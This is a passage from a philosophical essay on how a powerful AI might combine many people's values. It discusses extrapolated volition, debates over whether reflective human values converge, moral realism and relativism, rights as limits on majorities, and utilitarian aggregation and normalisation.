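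The mechanism is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Two sets of values can agree about ordinary choices but lead to very different outcomes when someone very powerful pursues either one as far as possible. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday matters with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But if they controlled the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Carlsmith uses a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which two train lines share a track through San Francisco, so it doesn't matter which you take until they split towards opposite ends of the region.

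How much a small difference between two people's values matters depends on what each person values and how those goods combine. Suppose Nora values both happiness and contact with reality, and she measures a future's value by multiplying the two. An AI has 100 units of effort to divide between them. Nora would choose 50 and 50, which is worth 2,500 to her. Sam cares only about happiness, so his AI spends all 100 units on it, and the result is worth 100 × 0 = 0 to Nora. If Sam cared slightly about reality and his AI divided its effort 95 to 5, the result would be worth 475 to her, or 19% of her ideal. But if Nora added the two goods instead of multiplying them, each of Sam's futures would be worth 100 to her, the same as her own. Carlsmith's worry is therefore most serious where one person gives no weight to something that another considers essential.

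Reflection might remove such differences, but Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky's argument about AIs gives a reason to doubt this. A mind's false beliefs get corrected when its predictions fail, but nothing comparable corrects its goals, so an AI that resolves its inner conflicts could end up with almost any goals. Human minds are also full of conflicts, and humans have different starting points. Carlsmith calls robust convergence among humans a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

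He doesn't claim it is false. He notes that extreme worry about small differences leads to absurdity, because reading a book might shift a person's values slightly, and she would then have to distrust her future self. He also expects that a great many humans would produce a much better future than paperclips. He argues that anyone who fears small errors in an AI's values needs to explain why small differences between people are safe.

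### The order in which people learn things

Even one person might end up with different values depending on the order in which the steps of reflection happen. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, imagines extrapolating Hitler's values. If he first learns everything about economics and sociology, he finds out that Jews didn't cause the troubles he blamed on them, and he gives up his antisemitism. If he first gains the power to edit his own mind, he may realise that learning could change his values and fix them in place before he learns more. Starting with knowledge seems better, but a biased mind handles new knowledge badly. It might therefore be better to improve his reasoning first, though that already involves editing his mind.

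A commenter objected that order matters only to people who reason badly. This is right for beliefs. The votes of Condorcet's jurors, for example, support a verdict equally strongly in any order. The commenter added that a Hitler who refuses to learn hasn't been extrapolated at all.

Reflection may not remove differences in taste. Someone who dislikes beer has no reason to train himself to like it, and someone who has acquired the taste is glad that he did. Both can know all the facts about beer and be content as they are. If cruelty and kindness are like tastes in this way, a person who knows all the facts can still be either cruel or kind, depending on his history.

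Yudkowsky had allowed for this in 2004, using "spread" for the range of outcomes a person's extrapolation might have and "muddle" for cases where her wishes contradict themselves, as when she would want a banana only if she didn't get one. Another commenter concluded that order is no problem for CEV, because the AI considers every route and looks for what the routes have in common.

But then the AI has to combine the views reached on different routes. Suppose a holder of B would come to prefer A on 70 of 100 equally likely routes and keep B on the other 30. The AI could count her as a holder of A, give A 0.7 of her vote and B 0.3, or decide that she has no settled view. The designers face the same choice about her possible selves as they did about the hundred agents.

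### A dispute about Vladimir Putin

In the most detailed recent argument about reflection, *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) asks what Putin would do with the future if he could learn anything, make himself wiser and stop worrying about losing power. (Both sides use "CEV" for one person's extrapolated volition, although "coherent" mainly refers to combining many people's.) Habryka has in mind people who would rather risk losing control of AI than let a rival country's leader control it. He thinks a future shaped by Putin's reflective values would probably be much better than an empty universe, or than one shaped by the values of a current language model left to itself.

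Habryka accepts that humans may diverge radically as they reflect, but claims that most of the results would be good. Two people might each create a world full of happy people and still prefer their own. The majority definition would still require a choice between the two worlds, but the person whose world wasn't chosen would have less to fear.

He argues that dictators do many cruel things because they need to. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to pay them off and crush his rivals, whatever he would like to do. Putin also has friends, and presumably people he loves. The struggle for power selects mainly for competence. In the comments, Habryka guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil. Picking one person out of Russia's roughly 145 million takes about 27 bits of information, and picking someone from the worst tenth takes only 3.3 of them, so even if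 the guess is right, most of the selection could have been for other traits.

Habryka grants that a victor might take revenge by torturing an enemy, or even thousands of enemies, forever. He thinks the good elsewhere would outweigh this unless the victor created new victims on a vast scale, which few people would want to do. He also doesn't expect much suffering as a by-product. The most efficient way to make beef is to grow muscle without a cow, and he expects other processes designed for a purpose to leave out suffering in the same way.

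Commenters disputed nearly every step of the argument. One denied that competence and cruelty are separate in politics, since reaching the top requires skill at stopping rivals from cooperating. In this view, Stalin's paranoia was how he prevented coups. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that many people enjoy dominating others for its own sake. He also argued that if a selfish ruler's cruelty wouldn't grow with the universe, his generosity might not either. The ruler might keep a small court at his mercy and store everything else to prolong his own life. Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children, and wants their children to have children, which would eventually fill the universe with people.

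Kaj Sotala described a kind of hatred that reflection might not remove. A man obsessed with hating Bob may understand that giving up his hatred would end Bob's pain, and so make sure he never gives it up. Habryka thought this was more like a dysfunctional loop than something people would endorse. He put the chance that Putin actively wants others to suffer at about 3%, and was more than 90% confident that Putin's extrapolated values would turn out well.

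Others doubted that Putin would reflect on his values at all, since he could make himself smarter without questioning what he wants. Habryka replied that he was discussing a Putin with a well-aligned AI and perhaps thousands of years to think, and agreed that most ways for Putin to gain such power would turn out worse. That concession makes the argument much less useful for deciding whom to trust with a real AI.

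Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a good outcome. One commenter would rather have no future than a paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physically possible. Habryka would accept the paradise, so the two could agree about everything Putin would do and still disagree about whether to prevent it.

### How common bad outcomes might be

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* reads Habryka as choosing between two views, that everyone would turn out kind or that everyone would except a few rare monsters. It argues that monsters, meaning people who would go on hurting others even when perfectly secure, are common, and gives a "very rough estimate" of between 5% and 50% of the population. It adds a group who would destroy what everyone, including themselves, values, such as a believer who concludes that life is suffering and ends it. It argues that kind people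 would use their new powers to stay kind, but people who don't care about others would see no reason to start caring.

One commenter guessed instead that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when nobody threatens them, and that this might be true of about 10% of people who gain supreme power. Another said that the post mixes up two kinds of cruelty. He thought that plenty of people might want revenge on particular enemies, but that fewer than 5% would want large-scale suffering after reflection.

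They also disagreed about what power selects for. According to the post, kind people drop out on the way to the top because they won't hurt others to get ahead. A critic replied that being willing to hurt people is different from enjoying it. You have to run to score in baseball, but people who love running don't necessarily make the best players. Someone who enjoys hurting rivals may waste effort on it and struggle to keep allies.

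Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what share of people are monsters. Suppose the odds of being a monster are ten times as high among the powerful as among people in general. If 1% of people are monsters, about 9% of the powerful are. If 5% of people are, the share among the powerful is about 34%, and if 50% are, it is 91%. Nobody has measured either the share of people who are monsters or the factor of ten.

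The post recommends extrapolating a group because its kind members may ask for good things for everyone, while the callous ones ask only for their own share. This works if the callous members are indifferent to what happens to other people. But the top of the post's range allows for fifty of the hundred to actively want others to suffer, and one more vote would give them Cederborg's 51%.

### Fanatics

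People who don't enjoy cruelty may still want others to suffer if they think the suffering is deserved. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and co-authors, defines fanaticism by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and willingness to use any means. It counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Sadists and psychopaths may resist reflection because they regard empathy as a weakness. Fanatics have a further motive to resist it, because they see doubt as a betrayal. The paper warns that fanatics may endorse their values even after idealisation, so an AI that faithfully served a fanatic could be worse than an AI that nobody controlled.

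In a survey of 1,084 people, 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan wanted evil people to suffer forever, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These respondents all agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever. They also chose "forever" when asked separately how long such people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserves this.

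These figures are alarming, but they measure what people say in a questionnaire, and the samples are small. The six countries average at most about 180 people each, so a result of 12% could easily be off by five points. Habryka expects religious cruelty to fade once people know the truth about the world. The survey makes this a little less likely, because some people still want a hell when asked to suppose that there is none. Ruthenis had suggested in the comments on Putin that eternal punishment may become part of a believer's picture of a just world and outlast his belief in God. Althaus and his co-authors, however, say that many fanatics are capable of reform.

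### Evidence from ordinary people

Both sides of this debate have to rely on evidence from people who have not been idealised. Supporters of convergence can point to the end of legal slavery and to disputes that ended when people learned the facts. Their opponents can point to moral philosophers, who spend their careers reflecting and still disagree about whether only consequences matter. But philosophers have only a few decades each and ordinary brains, so their disagreement doesn't show whether a thousand years of clearer thinking would end it.

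One commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* used hereditary rulers as examples of people who had already lived without much pressure. He thought that about half had ruled well, and that the rest had served the nobles around them and neglected everyone else. Another reader asked whether kings had simply encouraged the story that their advisers misled them. Even the good kings had rivals, limited knowledge and only a few decades to live.

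Nobody has observed an idealised human, and an AI could not settle whether reflection would remove the disagreement just by running the extrapolation. A critic of Habryka pointed out that the procedure has no agreed mathematical definition, and that a badly designed version might drive the simulated person mad. If an AI announced that all hundred agents would choose A after reflection, the forty who hold B would need some way to tell whether it had discovered what they really want or changed what they want.

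## Whether a minority is mistaken or only different

Suppose an AI extrapolates the values of all hundred agents, nobody doubts the procedure, and the split is still 60 to 40. It isn't obvious whether the forty are wrong, like someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, or only different, like someone who prefers tea to coffee, though the sixty will be tempted to say they are wrong.

Michael Smith, who later argued that all rational agents would converge, discussed a similar contrast between etiquette and morality. Smith (1989) suggests that people who care about etiquette see someone who couldn't care less about it as an outsider to avoid, and not really as someone who has made a mistake. He thinks we claim more than this when we criticize someone morally. On his view, someone who is indifferent to other people's pain has got something wrong.

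A minority has reason to fear both descriptions, because others may overrule it for its own good if they think it is mistaken, or stop listening to it if they think it is merely different.

### Error and difference

Yudkowsky distinguishes moral error from moral difference in his 2008 essay *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. He thinks a person's moral standard is more like a short computer program with a very long output than a list of the opinions she would give if asked, so she can be wrong about what her own standard implies. His example is a dispute about abortion between Bob, who thinks it is wrong, and Sally, who doesn't. Bob might have a false belief about what a fetus is aware of. He might be confused about consciousness, and so have adopted a rule about who counts as a person that he would drop if he understood it better. He might have decided to ignore his religious upbringing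 without noticing that it still affects his judgment enough to change his answer. Sally could make the same kinds of mistakes, so the example doesn't settle who is right about abortion.

A moral error, in this sense, is a failure to see what one's own standard implies. Two people disagree morally only if they share a standard, and then at least one of them is wrong about what it implies. People with different standards are like two machines, one built to make as many paperclips as possible and the other to make pencils. The machines will do different things, but neither has a false belief about what it "should" make.

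On this view, if the extrapolation corrected every mistake of Bob's kind, any split that remains among the hundred agents must come from different standards, and neither the forty nor the sixty would be mistaken. The philosopher Richard Chappell rejects this in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He argues that Bob and Sally can disagree even if no argument would ever move either of them. Some people are so unreasonable that only brain surgery would change their minds, and Chappell wants to be able to say that they are still wrong. He thinks morality by its nature involves standards that all fully reasonable agents share.

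Yudkowsky recommends treating other humans as sharing one's standard until proven otherwise. He says that even a psychopath shares it if, with full information, the psychopath would take a pill that made him care about others. Commenters doubted that this test would sort people as Yudkowsky expected. One guessed that plenty of ordinary people would take a pill that turned them into psychopaths if it had few social drawbacks. Another asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay man that, fully informed, he would want a pill to change his orientation. A third doesn't eat steak because he thinks cows may feel pain and fear death. He asked whether brain scans could bring him and a meat-eater into agreement. The reply was that the meat-eater already accepted those facts and still thought eating steak was a good idea.

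### A drug in the water supply

In another essay from 2008, *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky imagines that somebody slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. He might then kill, but he says killing still wouldn't be right.

The case is a better test of the majority definition if the drug gets into the water supply. Suppose 95 of the hundred agents drink it and come to approve of murder, while the other five drink bottled water. "Murder" here means killing innocent people who want to live, since if it meant wrongful killing, it would be wrong by definition. The 95 feel an urge to kill and are glad to have it, and no fact or argument changes their minds.

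Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. A drug that made people believe murder is right would not make it right, just as a drug that made everyone believe the earth is flat would not flatten it. On this view, the number of people on each side matters only as evidence, and a vote caused by a drug adds no evidence, nor does the vote of a newly made copy of a voter.

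Natural selection may have distorted everyone's moral judgment, which is a problem for realists. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that our moral attitudes spread because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, and that they would have spread whether or not they were true. Realists can answer that evolution also gave us a general ability to reason, which we have used to discover mathematics and might use to discover moral truths. That may be correct, but no instrument detects moral truth, and the 95 would be as sure as the five that they had reasoned correctly.

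A group relativist says that an act is wrong for a group if the group's standards condemn it. If the group's standards are those of most members, the drug makes murder right for the hundred, and the five who still say it is wrong are mistaken. A minority that disagrees with its group about what is wrong would always be mistaken. The first people to condemn slavery in a slave-owning society would have been saying something false, and it would have become true only once most people agreed with them.

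A relativist can avoid some of this by looking to a society's principles rather than its current opinions. Reformers often appealed to principles that their society already accepted, such as equality before God, and showed that slavery violated them. But this doesn't help the five if the drug has changed their neighbours' principles too. The relativist could also treat the five as a separate group, for whom murder is still wrong. But everyone belongs to many groups, such as a family, a church, a country and a species, and an AI would need to know which group's standards to follow.

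### Who "we" are

David Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, connected value to people's attitudes more carefully by defining a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so an addict who hates craving a drug desires the drug but doesn't value it. The ideal condition is full imaginative acquaintance, which means picturing as vividly and completely as possible what it would be like for the thing to happen.

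Lewis's definition deals well with weaker drugs. If the drug gave the 95 an urge to kill that they hated, they still wouldn't value killing. If they approved of killing only because they had never pictured it properly, picturing it would change their minds. But a strong enough drug could make people imagine a murder in every detail, including the victim's terror, and still be glad that they want to commit it.

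The answer then depends on who "we" are, one of five questions Lewis says his definition raises. If "we" are all hundred agents and a value must attract every one of us, neither murder nor leaving people alive is a value, because the five reject murder and the 95 reject leaving people alive. On the same reading, neither A nor B was a value before the drug. If a value only has to attract most of us, this is the majority definition again, with the added requirement that people use their imagination before they vote. If "we" are the speaker and people like her, each camp has its own values and neither contradicts the other.

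In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) calls this lack of convergence a recurring problem for such theories. A wide "we" may leave us with no values at all, and a narrow one makes it hard to see what people are arguing about.

Smith's paper, from the same symposium as Lewis's, replaces "us" with all rational creatures. Smith says that an act is right if a person would desire to do it after deliberating according to valid principles of reason. His example of such a principle is that if an act would relieve someone's pain, that counts in favour of doing it. If this principle is valid, the 95 violate a norm of reason when they give their victims' pain no weight, and their number is irrelevant. Smith admits that if no such principle is valid, every judgement of the form "this is right" is strictly false, though we might then settle for a less ambitious, relativist notion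 of rightness. Lewis thought that calling the disposition "rational" was only juggling with terms. Street's perfectly consistent Caligula supports Lewis, since it is hard to find a mistake in Caligula's reasoning apart from his cruelty.

### A standard that stays put

Yudkowsky agrees with the relativist that no moral law exists apart from minds, but he thinks murder stays wrong after the drug. He asks us to imagine a mind that automatically perceives the remainder when the number of objects in a group is divided by five. To such a mind, 17 apples would look "two-ish". No apple is labeled "two", but the perception is true because 17 is 3 × 5 + 2. If a drug made everyone see the 17 apples as "three-ish", everyone would be wrong.

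He thinks "right" refers to a calculation too, though a far larger one. It takes into account whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether there has been justice, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, so nobody can write it down in full. When we ask whether murder would be right after the drug, we apply this calculation to a world in which 95 people want to kill. Their wish to kill is part of the situation we're judging, but it doesn't replace the standard we judge it by. The answer is no, because people died who wanted to live.

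Chappell and others compare this to rigid designation. A rigid designator is an expression that refers to the same thing in every situation we use it to describe. "The tallest person in the world" isn't rigid, because if we imagine that everyone over six feet has died, it refers to someone else. "George Washington" is usually taken to be rigid, because it still refers to him when we imagine that he never became president. "What most people value" isn't rigid, since the drug changes which values it refers to. On this reading of Yudkowsky, "right" is rigid, so it refers to the same values even after the drug.

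An old puzzle is how many legs a dog would have if everyone called a tail a leg. The answer is four, because we are describing the dog in our language. People in that world could truly say "dogs have five legs", but they would mean something different by "legs". In the same way, the 95 might truly say "murder is right" in their language, but it is still wrong in ours.

Yudkowsky has resisted the label, saying that his point is about the calculation and not about words. Arbital calls rightness a "logical constant" that doesn't depend on the state of anyone's brain, although the speaker's extrapolated volition determines which constant it is.

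Critics challenge that last clause. A speaker who has taken the drug also fixes the meaning of "right" from his own extrapolated volition, which gives him a standard that approves of murder. If he learned the word after taking the drug, or if he is one of Dr Evil's trillion copies, his claim to his standard seems as good as ours. Chappell objects that on this theory we and the drugged man don't disagree, but only speak different languages. He also finds it suspicious that, because "right" gets its meaning from a person's own fundamental values, she can know in advance that those values are right. Carlsmith has a related worry about defining moral truth as the endpoint of one's own reflection. If reflection led someone to conclude that we should make as many bricks as possible, making bricks would be right.

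Yudkowsky answers some of this by saying that we know our own standards badly, so we can be wrong about our deepest values even though those values can't be wrong by their own standard. He also says the drugged man thinks murder is "frooter", a word Yudkowsky invents for something other than *better*. The drugged man may be correct about that, and we have no reason to care. But he has no reason to care about what is better either, so under this theory each of us should carry on as before. Asking which pill each would take doesn't help, because we would refuse the drug and he would refuse the antidote.

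The fixed standard therefore helps the forty holders of B only to a limited extent. The sixty can't make B wrong by having children or copying themselves. But if A and B come from different standards, each camp uses "right" to refer to its own standard. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Alienation and meta-ethics* concludes that moral discussion with an agent that endorses no moral theory at all is pointless, but that people whose moral views are similar enough can still say "that's wrong" and be understood. The hundred would have to find out by arguing whether A and B are similar enough.

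### What the drug case proves

The argument against the majority definition has three premises:

1. After the drug, most people approve of murder.
2. Murder is still wrong.
3. If majority support made values right, murder would then be right.

It follows that majority support doesn't make values right. The first premise describes the case and the third states the view being criticized, so the argument depends on the second. Realists accept that premise because the drug doesn't change moral facts, and Yudkowsky accepts it because the drug doesn't change what "right" refers to. So people who disagree about whether moral facts exist can all use the argument.

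A relativist will say that the second premise assumes what it is supposed to prove. We imagine the drugged world while still holding our undrugged values, so murder seems wrong there. The relativist can also explain why it would be wrong to put the drug in the water, since both the drugging and the killings that would follow are wrong by our present standards. On this view, other standards apply once the drug has taken effect, and there is no neutral way to compare them with ours.

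This reply is consistent, and I don't know of an argument that would make a determined relativist abandon it. But someone who accepts it has given up the usual reason for building an AI that follows the majority. If the designers would act to stop the drug, they are using their present standard to overrule a future majority. If they think only the majority's approval matters, they should be indifferent between an AI that satisfies people's values and one that drugs people until they value whatever is easiest to provide.

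A relativist could instead refuse to count attitudes that come from tampering. This gives the right answer about the drug, but teaching, advertising, grief and falling in love also change people's values. To decide which of these are tampering, the relativist needs a standard for good and bad ways of changing one's mind, and the 95 would not vote for the standard we would choose.

A defender of majorities can give a better reply by defining human values as what most people valued on some date before the drug, which makes her definition rigid too. She then has to defend her choice of date, as does anyone who fixes the baseline population in the past, but the drug case is no longer a counterexample. Cederborg's case still is, because the 51% who want to hurt the others are already the majority and nobody has drugged them. If hurting the 49% is wrong in that case, what most people value doesn't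 settle what is right, even when nobody has interfered with their values.

"Human values" can also be used descriptively, to mean whatever most humans value. The argument doesn't refute this usage, under which murder would be a human value after the drug. But an AI that served human values in this sense would help with the killing, and calling its goal "human values" would give nobody a reason to want it built.

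### Who certifies the standard

Designers who want a standard that doesn't depend on how many people hold a view could take one from a moral theory. Gabriel doubts that any current theory is the whole truth, because each of the main Western ones either has implausible implications in some situations or fails to give a clear answer. Even if one were true and the designers knew it, he argues, they couldn't prove it to everybody else. He follows the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people who reason well and in good faith will still reach different views about how to live. Other people therefore couldn't tell whether the designers were imposing the true morality or a false one.

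One reader of Wei Dai's story about Dr Evil proposed running CEV first on a small, hand-picked group of moral philosophers. Their extrapolated judgement would decide how much weight each mind gets, including any special exceptions, and the AI would then run CEV on everyone with those weights. The philosophers would presumably tell the AI to count the trillion Dr Evils as one person.

Another reader asked who would select the philosophers, and jokingly suggested a third stage in which an even smaller group did so. The problem is real, though. If everyone votes for the panel, Dr Evil's copies choose it. If experts choose it, somebody has to identify the experts. If the designers choose it, the process still starts from their own moral judgement, and the panel makes that harder to see.

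Two replies were made in defense of the proposal. The first is that a small group will build the AI in any case, so somebody has to be trusted. The second is that the panel's job is modest, because it only has to decide what is fair, not describe everything humanity cares about.

A panel that sets only the weights of the votes can still decide the result. If one holder of B has made thirty copies of herself, the panel chooses between A and B when it rules on whether the copies share a vote. The AI could ask the philosophers on the panel whether a rule is fair without telling them whom it favours, as universities hide students' names from examiners. This would prevent deliberate cheating, but the philosophers could still disagree. If nine philosophers split five to four on whether copies deserve full votes, somebody must decide whether five is enough, which is the kind of question the panel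 was supposed to answer for everyone else.

Every institution has this problem to some extent. Somebody appoints the judges of a supreme court, and somebody wrote the rules for appointing them. People accept this partly because judges retire, later courts overrule earlier ones, and legislatures can amend the law. A panel that permanently sets the weights of an extremely powerful AI would have none of these safeguards, so its mistakes would matter much more.

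Another suggestion was to drop the panel and ask everyone what is fair. Dr Evil's copies would supposedly answer that they don't care about fairness, and so have no influence on the rules. But a copy might sincerely believe that it is fair for Dr Evil to rule the universe. To reject that answer, the AI needs an idea of fairness that doesn't come from counting answers. Yudkowsky makes the point with three people who find a pie. If one of them is a psychopath who insists on all of it, a fair division is still a third each, because fairness isn't whatever everyone thinks is fair. In a later essay he adds that defining fairness that way would be empty, since the definition leaves out what people are thinking *about* when they think something is fair. Defining the valuable as whatever most people think is valuable has the same problem.

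A panel could also judge the result instead of setting the weights. In Arbital's version of CEV, the project's contributors do this with a veto, and the AI removes tactical thoughts from their extrapolated minds, such as the hope of getting something better on a second try. The entry also considers a simpler check, in which one person looks at the predicted future and answers 1 or 0. This person could sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, to keep the programmers from learning anything else that might tempt them to interfere.

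Such a check could stop the 95 drugged agents, but it could also stop a future that is better than the checker can appreciate. In Arbital's example, the ancient Greeks build CEV, look at the future it would bring about and are horrified that nobody in it dies gloriously in battle. If they choose not to look, they might miss a fault in the program that turns their world into paperclips. A check based on the checkers' moral standard protects others only as far as that standard is good.

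It may be easier to agree on a method than on an answer. Arbital describes two physicists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither wants an AI with the other's figure built in, and both would hate an AI that used something in between. But they can agree to let the AI work out the mass from evidence, because each expects to be right. The holders of A and B could agree on extrapolation for the same reason, as long as neither camp knows how it will turn out. This gives the contributors and everyone else a reason to cooperate early, but it doesn't give the loser a reason to accept the result once it is known. If the holders of B lose, they may learn only that they were outnumbered, whereas a physicist who loses learns that he was wrong about the electron.

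### Rights as limits on majorities

Designers can protect the five from the 95 without a complete moral theory. They could build in Gabriel's suggested constraints as a short list of rights and leave the rest to whatever rule combines people's values. The hundred could still vote on questions about forests, but the rights would prevent them from voting to allow murder.

Gabriel mentions two ways of understanding such rights. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described them as trumps, which defeat arguments from the general good, and Robert Nozick described them as side-constraints, which limit what one may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. Suppose an AI could prevent the five murders only by killing one innocent child. It would kill the child if its goal were to minimize murders, but not if it treated the right to life as a side-constraint, even though the five murders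 would then happen. Designers therefore have to decide what form a right takes as well as which rights to include. An AI with side-constraints would be safer for anyone whose death might be useful, but it would sometimes have to let others do worse things.

Neither form depends on how many people want the right violated, so rights protect a minority of one as well as a minority of 49%. But somebody has to write the list, and lists can protect the wrong things. Article V of the United States Constitution, for example, kept majorities from ending the import of slaves by barring any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress prohibit it.

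### Agreement for different reasons

Rawls thought people with different moral views might be able to write the list together. In what he called an overlapping consensus, they accept the same principles for different reasons. Gabriel thinks human rights are the best candidate for such a consensus. Some people accept human rights because they think human life is sacred, some because they see rights as terms of a contract between citizens and the state, and some because rights have a good record of reducing harm. Defenders of human rights have found support for them in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought. If such a consensus exists, an AI that respected human rights would not be imposing one group's morality on the others.

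It is less clear how much a standard based on human rights would cover. Gabriel notes that rights not to suffer certain things, such as violence, have wide support but leave most decisions open. Rights to things such as health care would guide an AI more, but fewer people accept them. Human rights also developed mainly as limits on states, so designers would have to work out what they require of an AI.

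Agreement on a list may also be shallower than it looks. Gabriel cites a review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on the ethics of AI, which found that many of them converge on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. It also found that the documents differ substantially about what these principles mean, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. Companies wrote more of the documents than any other kind of author, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. The review is decent evidence that people who write codes of ethics like the same words, but it gives little reason to think that the people AI will affect agree about what it should do.

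Rawls also distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each side keeps only because it isn't strong enough to break it. Suppose Cederborg's 51% accept a right against torture because they fear being outnumbered one day. Their agreement is a modus vivendi, and it ends when they get an AI that can keep them in power forever. If they accept the right because their own religion or philosophy requires it, they have a reason to respect it even when they could safely violate it. Designers who want rights to survive a large shift in power need an overlapping consensus, but a signed treaty doesn't show whether they have one.

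Neither kind of argument would persuade the 95 who took the drug, because nothing in their values supports a right to life for the five and they have no reason to fear the five. Rawls asked for agreement only among reasonable people, roughly those willing to offer others fair terms and keep to them. He thought a just society should restrain people who reject such terms, without having to persuade them first. That seems the right way to treat people who want to murder their neighbours. But somebody has to decide who is unreasonable, and majorities have often said this about minorities that only wanted to be left alone.

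Rawls had another device for justifying principles to people who reject them. He imagined people choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society or their own moral beliefs. They wouldn't know whether they were in the 51% or the 49%. Few people would accept a 49% chance of torment in exchange for a 51% chance of mild satisfaction, so they would choose to forbid the torment. But the 51% do know who they are, and they can ask why they should be bound by a choice they would have made only if they hadn't known what they valued. The best answer is that the 49% could ask the same question about any rule that favoured the 51%. That will persuade people who care about justifying rules to others, but the rest will have to be restrained.

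Rights do not settle most ordinary conflicts. Clearing a forest for farms or leaving it standing need not violate anyone's right to life, and people on both sides may be decent, informed and unwilling to change their minds. Even if all hundred agents accept the same list of rights, they still need a way to decide between A and B.

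## Ways of combining values that give a minority weight

If the hundred agents vote between A and B, the forty get nothing, even if they care far more than the sixty. A rule that gives them more must either use information that a vote leaves out, such as how strongly people feel, or limit what the larger side may do. Such rules also create new ways to gain influence, and some reward people for wanting terrible things.

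### Adding up utility

The best-known rule adds up what each outcome is worth to each person and picks the outcome with the highest total. The economist John Harsanyi gave an influential argument for it in 1955. In his argument, utilities are numbers that represent a person's preferences, including her preferences between gambles. If she is indifferent between tea and a coin toss that gives her coffee or water, her utility for tea is halfway between her utilities for coffee and water. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions.

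Harsanyi assumed that every member of a group is consistent in this sense, that the group's own ranking is too, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utility U must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The group is indifferent whenever all its members are, so its utility U can depend only on theirs. A fair coin toss between two prospects gives each member the average of her utilities for the two, and it must also give the group the average of its own. A weighted sum of the members' utilities has this property, but their product and their minimum don't. If the group also follows any member's preference when everyone else is indifferent, all the weights can be positive.

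Adding up utilities protects a minority that has more at stake. Suppose an act would give 51 agents one unit of utility each and take ten units from each of the other 49. A majority would approve it, but the total is 51 − 490 = −439, so an AI that maximises the sum rejects it. When everyone has the same amount at stake, though, the minority does no better than in a vote. If 60 agents want A, 40 want B, and each gains one unit from getting her way, A is worth 60 and B 40. A lottery that gave B a 40% chance would be worth 52, so the AI would always choose A. The economist Peter Diamond raised roughly this objection to Harsanyi's argument in 1967, saying that a group may reasonably prefer a fair lottery to an outcome that is certain to favour one side.

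The figures of one and ten units also depend on a common scale, which Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply. Doubling all of a person's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged, so we can't tell from her preferences how large her units are compared with anyone else's. If the AI gave the 49 a weight of one-tenth, the total would be 51 − 49 = 2 and it would go ahead. People often compare strength of feeling, as when a parent decides which child needs the window seat more, but an AI would need a method that both the 51 and the 49 had reason to accept.

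Even on a scale everybody accepts, copies can outweigh suffering. If the 51 make 440 copies of themselves, 491 supporters gain one unit each and the 49 lose 490 between them, so the total is +1 in favour of the act. A single supporter could produce the same total without any copies by wanting the act enough to gain 441 units from it instead of one. This rule therefore gives an agent that can edit its own mind a reason to make itself care that much.

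### Giving everyone the same scale

Designers who can't compare people's feelings directly can rescale each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same spread. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, compares several ways to do this. The paper is mainly about how one person should weigh moral theories she is unsure about, but comparing theories has the same mathematical form as comparing people. Range normalisation sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1. Variance normalisation replaces each utility u with (u − m)/s, where m is the average of her utilities over all outcomes and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from the average. The paper tentatively favours variance normalisation as the method that most plausibly gives each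 person or theory an "equal say".

Neither method helps the 49 if the AI rescales utilities separately for each decision. When the only options are to act or not to act, rescaling makes the gap between them the same size for everyone, so the act wins by 51 to 49. A loss of ten units can count as large only if the scale also includes everything else the person cares about. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord recommend a broad scale that covers all the choices someone might face, and show that rescaling for one decision at a time can produce cycles like Condorcet's.

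When range normalisation covers a broad range of outcomes, it shrinks the ordinary wishes of anyone who dreads one of them. Suppose Heaven is worth 1 to a person, nothing is worth 0 and Hell is worth −100. Her utilities span 101 units, so the gap between Heaven and nothing becomes 1/101. For someone whose worst possible outcome is nothing rather than Hell, the same gap is 1, so he would outweigh a hundred people like her in a choice between Heaven and nothing.

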